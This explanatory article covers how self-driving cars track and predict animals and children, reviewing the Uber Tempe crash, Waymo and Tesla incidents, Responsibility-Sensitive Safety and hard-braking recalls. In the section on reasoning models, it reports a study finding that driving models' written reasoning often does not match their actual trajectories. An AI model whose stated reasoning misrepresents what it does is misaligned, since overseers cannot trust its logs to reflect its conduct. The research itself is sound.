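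If Pierce is right that the car never slowed, the software may have missed the duck, or detected it but treated it as too small to brake for. The duck may also have stepped out too late for braking to help. These explanations call for different remedies, and Avride's statements to Axios are consistent with all of them. Poor equipment is less likely, since Avride's website says its cars carry several lidars, radars and cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck*.

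Tesla, whose robotaxis rely on cameras, has been more specific about its difficulty. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that the Austin service would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that the cars struggle to see after dark, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, attributes the difficulty to low contrast. Low contrast may also have hidden the grey deer from a Tesla's camera in the accident described earlier. Lidar should help here because it supplies its own light, but Musk has called it "a fool's errand".

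Waymo's videos offer some support for lidar. At a conference in 2025, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai showed clips of its lidar detecting people about to jump into the road when the cameras had not, according to Fortune (2025). However, Waymo selected the clips, and its cars do hit animals. American regulators had recorded at least 14 animal collisions involving Waymo taxis since 2021, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot after a Waymo taxi struck a small dog in San Francisco.

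*Koppla husdjuren*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that Waymo attributes that collision and the death of a cat named KitKat to the animals appearing suddenly and from difficult angles. Waymo called a collision that killed a dog in May 2023 "unavoidable" in a filing, according to Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat*. That may be true, but a collision can become unavoidable because the software took too long to detect the animal, and collision counts don't show how often this happens.

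### Matching detections to tracks

Once the software has detected the dog and the child, it has to work out which new detection belongs to which track. A typical tracker first uses each track's last position and speed to estimate where the object should be now. It rules out detections that are too far from that estimate, then pairs the rest with tracks so as to make the total mismatch as small as possible. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the mismatch between track *i* and detection *j*, the tracker looks for the pairing with the smallest

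Σ *c*(*i*, *j*)

added up over all the pairs. The mismatch may be a simple distance, or it may include differences in size, speed and appearance. The tracker then updates each track with its new detection and starts a new track for anything left over.

Suppose the dog turns back towards the kerb and passes in front of the child, who is running out after it. In one scan the dog is 2.0 m from the kerb and running back at 5 m/s, while the child is 1.4 m from the kerb and running out at 3 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the car detects objects at 1.5 m (the dog) and 1.7 m (the child).

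| Pairing | Total distance from last positions | Total distance from estimated positions |
|---|---|---|
| Each track gets the right detection | 0.8 m | 0 m |
| The two tracks swap | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

A tracker that matches new detections only to the last known positions would pair them wrongly, because the child and the dog have run past each other. This error, called an identity swap, assigns the child's track to the dog, which is returning to the kerb, and the dog's label and history to the child, who is running further into the road. The planner could then accelerate as if the child were leaving the road. A tracker that accounts for motion pairs them correctly.

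Allowing for motion is less reliable when the child and the dog are hard to tell apart. A large dog in front of a small child can hide the child's legs and much of the body, and the lidar points from both may merge into a single object. If they stay merged for half a second, the child could have stopped or gone another 1.5 m, and the dog could have stopped or gone another 2.5 m. When they separate, there may be more than one plausible way to match the new detections to the child and the dog. Height and colour help, since a detection 1.2 m tall is unlikely to be the dog, but much of the height difference disappears if the child bends down to grab the dog's collar.

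The tracker can also lose the child. If it finds no separate detection for the child, it can continue the track for a while using estimated motion alone, but it must eventually delete the track, or the software will keep tracking people who are no longer there. If it deletes the track too soon, the child reappears as a new object with no history, and waiting for fresh readings can easily add 0.2 seconds to the system delay. In the earlier stopping-distance example, that extra delay raised the impact speed by about 5 mph.

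A swapped or lost track may cause little trouble if the car is already stopping for everything in the lane. These errors do more harm when the planned response depends on an object's label, for example if the software brakes hard for a child but only gently for a dog.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In the best-documented tracking failure in a self-driving car, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The road was dry and had street lighting. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was going 44 mph, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software's classification of her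 and its prediction of her path changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
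| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software forecast an object's path from its previous positions and a goal based on its label. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal, so it assumed that the object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. Between the labels at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, a person walking at an ordinary pace would have moved about 1.4 m. That should have been enough to show that she was crossing, but the software didn't use her earlier positions in the forecast after the label changed.

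The software probably had another problem besides losing the history. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software could build up as much as a second of history. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane, apparently because it gave the assumed goal more weight than the sideways movement. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it had continuously labelled them as a pedestrian, but the NTSB also says that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

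The software recognised the danger too late for the car to stop in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. A calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop and had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software had classified the pedestrian as a bicycle in the next lane.

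Uber's car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then held off braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. By the time it ended, the software could not avoid the collision within its limits. The design did not allow maximum braking just to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was going 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

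The pause may have made less difference than it seems. Braking immediately, with the same limit on how quickly braking could build up, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With full braking of 7 m/s² available at once, it would have been about 17 mph. An earlier, correct forecast could have prevented the collision.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor and found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

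### Changes in tracking since Tempe

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to use maximum braking even when that can only reduce the force of a collision. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). That would have been enough time, since the car needed to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. But Uber's engineers had already studied this crash closely, which made it an easier test than a street they had never seen.

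The remedy is to track an object's movement separately from its classification. A tracker can assign probabilities to the possible labels, such as 50% bicycle, 30% pedestrian and 20% unknown, while it updates position and speed from every detection. New evidence then changes the probabilities without erasing the record of movement. This would help when a child bends over a dog and their outline might look like a person in one scan and an animal in the next. The idea was not new in 2018, so the crash suggests a bad design more than a limit on what trackers could do at the time.

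Some newer systems use a neural network to carry information about each object from one moment to the next, instead of relying only on hand-written matching rules. The network can learn to use clues that matching by distance alone ignores, such as a person's posture. But if it keeps no explicit record of which detection it assigned to which object, identity swaps can be harder to find afterwards. Developers publish little about how often the trackers in their commercial cars lose or swap objects, so outsiders can't say how much better these trackers are than those of 2018.

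### Separate forecasts and joint prediction

Perfect tracking tells the planner where the dog has been. Forecasting where it will go is harder, because the dog's path depends on the squirrel's. The simplest approach is to forecast each road user separately and multiply the probabilities. If *s* is a path for the squirrel and *d* a path for the dog, the probability of the pair is

*P*(*s*, *d*) = *P*(*s*) × *P*(*d*)

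This is correct only if the two move independently. Joint prediction, which forecasts how several road users will move together, can instead use

*P*(*s*, *d*) = *P*(*s*) × *P*(*d* | *s*)

where the last term is the probability that the dog takes path *d* given that the squirrel takes path *s*.

Suppose the squirrel has a 60% chance of continuing across the road and a 40% chance of turning back. Whichever it does, the dog has a 90% chance of doing the same. The dog's overall chance of continuing is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, and its chance of turning back is 42%.

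| Squirrel | Dog | Separate forecasts | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | Carries on | 35% | 54% |
| Carries on | Turns back | 25% | 6% |
| Turns back | Carries on | 23% | 4% |
| Turns back | Turns back | 17% | 36% |

Each forecast is exactly right about its own animal, but combining the two as if they were separate gives badly wrong probabilities. The combined forecast gives a 48% chance that the animals split up, when the true figure is 10%, and less than half the correct probability that both run back across the car's lane. A planner using these numbers might stop for a split that is unlikely to happen, or move into the space behind the animals just before they return to it.

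Joint prediction helps most once the squirrel has committed to a direction. If the squirrel turns back, joint prediction immediately raises the dog's estimated chance of turning back from 42% to 90%. Separate forecasting can't make this update until the dog itself turns. If the dog reacts 0.3 seconds after the squirrel, a car at 25 mph travels more than 3 m in that time.

Even with a good joint prediction, a planner can choose a bad plan if it considers only the most likely outcome. In the table, that outcome is that both animals carry on, and a planner that considered nothing else would be wrong 46% of the time. The planner needs to weigh each outcome by the harm it would cause, and prefer a speed that lets the car respond safely to several of them. This matters more once the child is in view, because even a small chance that the child follows the dog back across the lane justifies slowing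 down.

The main obstacle to joint prediction is the number of possible combinations of paths. If the software considers six possible paths for each road user, three road users produce 216 combinations and ten produce about 60 million. In 2022, researchers at MIT and Tsinghua University published a method called M2I that reduces the work by predicting who will influence whom. *Anticipating others' behavior on the road* (Zewe, 2022) describes how it works for two road users. One network infers which of them will go first and which will yield. A second forecasts possible paths for the one going first, as though the other were absent. A third forecasts how the other will react to each of those paths. The method then calculates the probability of each pair of paths over the next eight seconds and keeps the six most likely pairs.

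The researchers trained M2I on recordings from Waymo's cars and compared its forecasts with what the road users did. It was more accurate than the other models they tested, including a recent one from Waymo, and its forecasts had the fewest overlapping paths. An overlap is a predicted collision between two road users. Collisions are rare in real traffic, so many overlaps suggest that a model forecasts each road user's path without sufficiently accounting for the other's.

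A chase fits the structure of M2I fairly well. The squirrel influences the dog and the dog influences the child, so the same method could in principle be extended to

*P*(*s*, *d*, *c*) = *P*(*s*) × *P*(*d* | *s*) × *P*(*c* | *d*)

where *c* is the child's path. Zewe reports that the researchers expected to be able to link forecasts for more than two road users like this, although their initial work covered only pairs.

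M2I itself may not cope, for several reasons. It learned from vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and it has to predict who yields to whom, which has no obvious answer for a dog chasing a squirrel. It also can't represent two road users who influence each other, such as drivers edging forward at a four-way stop because neither knows who should go first. Similarly, a dog may stop because a child called it, and the child may then stop running because the dog did. M2I also keeps only the six most likely results, so it may discard an unlikely path that puts the child in front of the car.

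More recent designs can also include the car's own movement in the forecast. The Waymo system described earlier uses one component both to predict other road users and to generate the car's trajectory. That could help with a chase, but a high average score on recorded traffic would be weak evidence that it does. Most such traffic consists of adults and vehicles behaving predictably, so a model could forecast children and dogs badly and still score nearly as well.

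### The toddler in the San Francisco crosswalk

A young child can move in ways that a driverless car fails to predict. On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. Maxwell (2026) relays Fisher's and Waymo's accounts from the San Francisco Chronicle in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*.

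Fisher said a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He said the car had signaled that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop. "I think my child could have very easily been killed," he told the Chronicle. Waymo said its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it.

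Both accounts suggest that detection worked, so the dispute is about what the car did next and when. A car may start to pull away because its software forecasts that a walking child will be out of its path by the time it reaches her. If she falls, that forecast is wrong, and the software has to replace it with one in which she stays in the road. Her outline also changes from upright to low and wide, so the software may relabel her, and a tracker that handled a change of label as Uber's did in 2018 could lose the record of her earlier movement. Neither account indicates that this happened to the Waymo.

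The 4 m gap doesn't settle the dispute, because the car could have stopped at that distance either for the girl on its own or only when her father stepped in. On the braking assumptions used earlier, a car at 10 mph needs 3.7 m to stop, and one that has just left a stop sign is probably going slower. The car's log should show whether the command to brake came before or after the stroller entered its path. Waymo's statement, as Maxwell relays it, gives the order of events but no timings.

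## Anticipating someone who is not yet visible

Joint prediction works only for road users that the software is already tracking. When a dog runs into the road, a child chasing it may still be hidden behind a parked van, so the software is not yet tracking the child or predicting where the child will go. A careful driver slows down anyway, because somebody may be running after the dog.

In the older version of this example, a ball rolls into the road. Adams, in *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, quotes a 2012 statement that a person who sees the ball might expect a child to follow, but that artificial intelligence "cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking". Adams thinks the statement is out of date because of progress since then. He considers anticipating the child easy compared with programming what the car should do about it.

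### From the dog to the child

Suppose a car passes a billion gaps between parked cars (all the numbers are invented). At 50 of the gaps, a child runs out just ahead of the car, and one of those 50 children is chasing a dog. At another 100 gaps, a dog runs out with nobody behind it. Before anything appears, the chance that a child will run out at any one gap is 1 in 20 million. Once a dog has appeared, the chance is about 1%, because one of the 101 dogs has a child behind it.

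This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a child once the car has detected a dog:

*P*(child | dog) = *P*(dog | child) × *P*(child) / *P*(dog)

Here *P*(dog | child) is 1 in 50, *P*(child) is 1 in 20 million and *P*(dog) is 101 in a billion. A child is about 200,000 times more likely when there is a dog, but the probability is still only about 1 in 100.

A ball is stronger evidence than a dog that a child is about to follow. If five of the 50 children are chasing a ball, and another 20 balls roll out with nobody following, the chance that a child is following a given ball is 5 in 25, or 20%. Something has to set a ball moving, and that is often a child, whereas dogs run into roads on their own.

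Further details change the estimate. If half of the dogs with a child behind them trail a lead, but only 5% of the other dogs do, then a trailing lead raises the chance of a child from 1% to about 9%. The squirrel is harder to interpret. It explains why the dog is running, so there is less reason to think that a child is chasing the dog in play. But a dog that bolts after a squirrel may have just pulled free of somebody, who may run after it.

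Software that learns from recorded traffic may not learn any of this. If one in every 101 dogs that run into the road has a child behind it, there is a better than one in three chance that a developer's 100 recordings of such dogs include no children. A network trained on those recordings could learn that children do not follow dogs into the road.

### How much slowing a small chance justifies

Slowing down is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the delay. If *p* is the probability of a child, the car should slow down when

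*p* > delay / harm prevented if a child appears

with both measured in the same units, such as seconds.

Suppose that the child, if there is one, is equally likely to emerge 4 m, 8 m or 12 m ahead. Suppose also that harm grows with the square of the impact speed, that hitting a child at 20 mph is as bad as 10,000 hours of delay, and that the car holds its reduced speed for 30 m. The results below use the same delay and braking as the earlier stopping-distance examples.

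| Speed past the gap | Child at 4 m | Child at 8 m | Child at 12 m | Extra time over 30 m | Chance of a child that justifies slowing this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph | Hits at 21 mph | Hits at 13 mph | None | |
| 20 mph | Hits at 20 mph | Hits at 12 mph | Stops | 0.7 seconds | 1 in 32 million |
| 15 mph | Hits at 13 mph | Stops | Stops | 1.8 seconds | 1 in 10 million |
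| 10 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops | 4.0 seconds | 1 in 2.4 million |

Each figure in the last column compares a speed with the next one up. At an ordinary gap, where the chance of a child is 1 in 20 million, the car should pass at about 20 mph. After the dog, the chance is 1%, about 24,000 times the chance needed to justify 10 mph. This result doesn't depend much on how the harm is valued. If hitting the child were only a hundredth as bad as assumed, a 1% chance would still be far more than enough to justify 10 mph.

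Location and time of day can also raise the chance enough, even with no dog or ball in sight. If children are 20 times as likely to run out near a school at drop-off time, the chance at each gap is 1 in a million, which justifies driving at 10 mph.

A large reduction in speed can make sense even if the chance that a child will follow the dog is low or not accurately known. In practice, how much the car can slow depends on how much time it has and how hard it can brake without causing a crash behind it.

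The calculation also helps decide how long the car should stay slow after the dog has gone. Suppose a following child is equally likely to emerge at any moment in the five seconds after the dog. After four seconds with no child, the chance that one will still emerge has fallen from 1% to 0.2%, which is still thousands of times the chance needed to justify driving at 10 mph. At that speed a car covers 12 m in 2.7 seconds, so in most cases it should stay slow until it has passed the gap.

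### Assuming a person behind every obstruction

A developer can avoid estimating probabilities by having the car assume that somebody may be behind anything that blocks its view. The car then keeps to a speed at which it can stop before it reaches the nearest place where a hidden person could enter its path. If that place is a distance *D* ahead, the system delay is *t* and the deceleration is *a*, the highest acceptable speed is

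*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*

A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within 12 m from about 22 mph, within 8 m from about 17 mph and within 3 m from about 9 mph.

The formula works well for a blind corner or a single parked lorry, but not for a row of parked cars. There is always another gap just ahead of the bumper, so *D* and the acceptable speed are both close to zero.

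To get past the row at all, the developer has to assume something about how fast a hidden person can move. Say the parked cars are a distance *y* to the side of the car's path and a child comes out at speed *u*. The child needs *y*/*u* seconds to get in the way. If the child emerges too close for the car to stop, the car can avoid hitting the child only by getting past the gap first. It covers its stopping distance in *t* + *v*/2*a* seconds at a steady speed, so it needs

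*v* ≤ 2*a*(*y*/*u* − *t*)

| Distance between the parked cars and the car's path | Child walks out at 1.5 m/s | Child runs out at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 mph | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 26 mph | 5 mph |
| 3 m | 47 mph | 16 mph |

These speeds only prevent the front of the car from hitting the child, who could still run into its side. Even this protection depends on the software correctly deciding whether to brake or carry on.

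The acceptable speed depends heavily on whether the child is assumed to be walking or running. With 1 m of clearance, a car can go at 5 mph if it allows only for a walking child, but it cannot go at all if it allows for a running one. Where the road has room, moving over by a metre helps more than most reductions in speed.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to make such assumptions explicit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS sets out rules of careful driving in mathematical form, including a safe distance to the vehicle in front and a duty of caution where the view is limited. The safe distance is

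*d* = *vt* + *gt*²/2 + (*v* + *gt*)²/2*a* − *w*²/2*b*

where *v* is the speed of the car behind, *t* its response time, *g* the hardest it might accelerate during that time, and *a* the braking it can be relied on to apply afterwards. The speed of the vehicle in front is *w*, and *b* is the hardest it might brake.

For an obstacle that isn't moving along the road, such as a child crossing it, *w* is zero. If the car isn't accelerating either, the formula reduces to the ordinary stopping distance. But a car speeding up again at 2 m/s² after the dog has gone needs about 16.4 m to stop from 25 mph, instead of 14.5 m.

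Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is designed to ensure that a car never causes a crash as long as everybody else behaves within stated limits. If a child runs out faster than the model's limit for children, the car may hit the child and still have followed every rule. The limit therefore determines both how fast the car drives and whether it is at fault under the model.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, sets out which "reasonably foreseeable" assumptions about other road users a developer's safety model has to consider, such as how fast they may move, how hard they may brake and how long they may take to respond. It does not set values for these assumptions, so cars from two developers who both follow the standard can pass the same parked van at very different speeds.

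The main objection to assuming a person behind every obstruction is that cars would have to drive very slowly, usually when nobody is there. A 400 m street lined with parked cars takes almost three minutes to drive at 5 mph, compared with 36 seconds at 25 mph. Other drivers would lose patience, and some would overtake where they shouldn't.

The objection is strong against a fixed worst-case assumption but much weaker against one that changes with the evidence. A car cannot reasonably allow for a running child at every gap in every street. But after a ball or a dog has come out of a gap, a running child is reasonably foreseeable there, and allowing for one delays the car by a few seconds.

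American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be about to cross, perhaps while hidden behind the bus. Waymo's cars have had trouble even with this explicit rule. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the company's 2025 software fix had failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one earlier incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

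### Models that reason about the scene

Developers can write rules for balls and school buses, but not for everything that suggests a hidden person. Some hope that a model with broad knowledge of the world will infer that someone may be hidden without needing a specific rule. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, for example, produce a trajectory along with a written explanation of the scene and what the car should do. After detecting the dog, such a model might write that a child could be following and that the car should slow down.

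This would help only if the car then slowed down. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether models' actions match their written reasoning. Over two years, the researchers recorded 1,000 unusual scenarios on city, suburban and fast roads, with six camera views of each. The collection, KITScenes LongTail, includes road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and night driving.

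The researchers ran ten models on the test scenarios, four built for driving, three for robotics and three for general use. A small language classifier identified the steering and acceleration actions in each model's written reasoning, and the researchers compared these with the actions in the model's trajectory. In one example, the written reasoning was that the lane was partly closed, so the car would slow down and steer slightly left. A model can produce this reasoning and then output a trajectory that goes straight on at the same speed.

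The models' trajectories often didn't match their written reasoning. The share of scenarios in which every written action matched the trajectory ranged from 3% to 50%. The researchers scored trajectories from 0 (a crash) to 10 (driving like an expert) and, when the written and executed actions disagreed, checked which scored better. The table gives results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Built for | All actions matched | Trajectory score | Written action better, when one was |
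|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robotics | 50% | 3.65 | 76% |
| OneVL | Driving | 39% | 3.91 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General use | 39% | 4.05 | 61% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 14% | 5.06 | 38% |
| Molmo2-ER | Robotics | 3% | 2.15 | 80% |

The reasoning of eight of the ten models was usually better than their driving. When the researchers extracted the written actions and converted them into trajectories with a simple model of vehicle motion, those trajectories scored higher than the ones the eight models produced themselves.

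Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, were exceptions. They produced the best trajectories of any models in the test, and they would have driven worse if they had followed their written reasoning. Wagner and colleagues describe this as good driving that ignores a worse plan. However, some of the difference comes from the simple motion model that converted written actions into trajectories. Even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when the researchers converted them the same way, so written actions were at a disadvantage.

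The written reasoning also had little influence on the Alpamayo models' driving. When the researchers hid it from the part of Alpamayo 2 that produces the trajectory, the score went from 5.06 to 5.10. Raising the randomness of the reasoning until it became nonsense changed both models' trajectories only moderately.

Requiring every action to match is strict, since the researchers compared four actions in each scenario. 56% of Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched. The test also had no reacting traffic, and the researchers' list of scenario types does not include hidden pedestrians. So the results do not show how well any of these models would anticipate the child.

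They do show that a log entry mentioning a child would be poor evidence that the car had prepared for one. Alpamayo 2 might also slow down for the dog without mentioning a child. A developer who wants to know whether a model anticipates a child has to compare the car's speed after the dog appears with its speed when no dog does.

Reasoning models may still be useful. Three of the four driving models that write out their reasoning scored higher than all three that don't. Wagner and colleagues suggest having the language model choose the actions and conventional control software carry them out. For a chase, the reasoning model could do even less, only raising the estimated chance of a hidden person. A simple rule could then lower the car's top speed.

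### Human drivers and a second hazard

People learn to anticipate hidden hazards, some better than others. Researchers often measure this skill by showing drivers videos of a road and recording how soon they respond to a developing hazard. Britain's driving theory exam has included such a test since 2002. Experienced drivers generally do better than new ones, though not in every study.

Pradhan and colleagues tested anticipation more directly in *Using Eye Movements to Evaluate Effects of Driver Age on Risk Perception in a Driving Simulator* (2005). They recorded where drivers looked on simulated roads that included places where a pedestrian or vehicle could be hidden. New drivers were much less likely than experienced ones to look towards the place where a hidden hazard could emerge. The claim that a human driver would have expected the child is therefore false for many drivers.

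People may find a second hazard harder to spot than the first. Radiologists who have found one abnormality in a scan are more likely to miss another, an effect psychologists call a subsequent search miss. In *Dual-target hazard perception* (2019), Sall and Feng asked whether identifying one hazard could also hinder a driver from finding a second. The effect is much better established for medical scans than for driving, but it would be a serious problem when a child chases a dog into the road, because the driver's eyes follow the dog across while the child comes out from where the dog started.

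Even a driver who sees the child immediately may brake late. Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central Interference in Driving*, had people follow a car in a simulator and brake when its brake lights came on. They also had to report, by voice or by pressing a button, how many times a signal had occurred. The closer together the two tasks came, the longer people took to brake. This is probably because the brain chooses responses one at a time, so the second choice has to wait, even when it is as well practised as braking.

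The experiment is only a rough guide to the chase, because counting signals is unlike responding to a dog. A driver already braking for the dog doesn't need to choose a new response for the child. The delay matters more if the driver has decided to steer round the dog or carry on, and then has to reverse that decision.

An ADS does not have this bottleneck, because its software can update the dog's track and start one for the child in the same cycle.

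### The Santa Monica collision

The Waymo collision of 23 January 2026, whose braking figures appear earlier, is the clearest real case in which there were warnings before a hidden child appeared. According to the NTSB, the car let a passenger out in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street at about 8:30 that morning. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

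Five vehicles were queuing at the stop sign by the school, in the lane opposite the Waymo. The nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, went round its front and ran across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was coming from the front of the queue, so the Suburban was between it and her. The Waymo was going 17 mph before it braked. It hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb.

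Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge (Awan, 2026, *NHTSA opens investigation after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child in Santa Monica*). Nobody has published evidence against this, and the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph, which suggests it responded quickly. The dispute is about whether it should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Besides the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles mentioned earlier, the document notes that the incident happened during school drop-off hours. NHTSA says the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue of cars. A queue would have been a stronger warning, because children are likely to be getting out of cars lined up outside a school at drop-off time, whereas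 a double-parked SUV is an obstruction that might hide anyone.

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, well above the car's published speed of 17 mph. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) before, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The published speed is consistent with the car holding back because of the school or speeding up as it left the zone, since gentle acceleration would be enough to take it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance.

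Driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had been going 15 mph, it would have stopped at least 0.4 m short of her, assuming it braked at 7 m/s². She was running from the car's left to its right and had nearly crossed its path when the right side of its front hit her, so she might also have got clear if the car had arrived slightly later.

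BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* argues that a human driver would take more care, knowing that children near a school behave unexpectedly and that a double-parked SUV makes them harder to see. Riggs, the University of San Francisco researcher quoted earlier, defended Waymo in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, pointing out that its cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones. Both can be right, because Riggs is comparing Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers rather than with the careful driver BGR describes.

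Waymo's comparison with a modelled attentive human, who hits the girl at about 14 mph, doesn't resolve this because the modelled human approaches at the same speed as the car. The company told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*) that its car's lower impact speed demonstrated "the material safety benefit" of its system. Wessling (2026) wrote in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video.

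Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Where she crossed may matter for legal fault but has little bearing on whether the car should have expected her, since the reason to slow down near a school is that children run out between vehicles.

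NHTSA has asked Waymo for evidence that would settle much of this. It requested video synchronised with data on the car's speed, acceleration, planned path and predictions about other road users, and an explanation of how the cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers.

Both federal investigations were still open when last reported. The NTSB, which has video from the car and from a school camera, said in March 2026 that it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not yet determined the probable cause. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, an Albanian news report from November 2026, said that NHTSA was still investigating the collision, separately from its query about school buses.

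## When the response to one hazard creates the next

A driverless car can respond to one hazard in a way that creates another, such as by braking hard, swerving or stopping where it blocks other people. It can also stop safely for a dog but set off again too soon and run over a child who has come to fetch the dog.

### Braking with somebody close behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 mph, one behind the other, and the front car brakes. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The harder the front car brakes, the bigger the gap the driver behind needs.

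| Front car's braking | Distance it takes to stop | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 20.8 m | 5.9 m |
| 5 m/s² | 12.5 m | 13.2 m |
| 7 m/s² | 8.9 m | 16.8 m |

With a gap of 10 m, the driver behind can avoid a crash if the front car brakes at the gentlest rate in the table, but full braking leads to a crash at about 22 mph. If the two cars weigh the same, stay in contact and keep braking, the crash pushes the front car forward by about 1.7 m, which is enough to hit a child it had stopped just short of.

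The planner should therefore consider what is behind the car when choosing how hard to brake for a squirrel. For a child, it should normally brake fully even if another car is close behind, because the people in that car have seat belts and airbags and the child has no such protection. Slowing early for the dog makes it easier to stop for the child without being hit from behind. If both cars have already slowed to 10 mph when the child appears, the driver behind needs a gap of only 6.7 m, even if the front car then brakes as hard as it can.

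The case for braking regardless is weaker when a motorcyclist is behind, and two NHTSA investigations suggest that this matters. The agency investigated Cruise, General Motors' now-defunct robotaxi company, over needlessly hard braking. It counted 7,632 hard-braking events, appropriate or not, and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of those involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and caused an injury. In a similar investigation of Zoox, NHTSA found four crashes, all involving vulnerable road users. Three of them caused injuries.

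Two of the Zoox crashes happened within a week in April 2024, both with safety drivers aboard. In Las Vegas, according to Zoox, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it just as a motorcyclist accelerated to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which helped cause the motorcycle to hit the car.

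Cruise had the same problem. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) says the three crashes that prompted the investigation began when the software braked hard in response to someone approaching fast from behind. It could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, and the car's sensors were less precise at short range. The software could also brake for a danger ahead that did not exist.

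Both companies recalled their software, but neither accepted that it was defective. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, though its recall report gives no figures. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise disputed the need for a recall but agreed to one to resolve the matter. Zoox argued that the situations were unlikely and the crashes not severe, and said that neither problem had recurred since April 2024.

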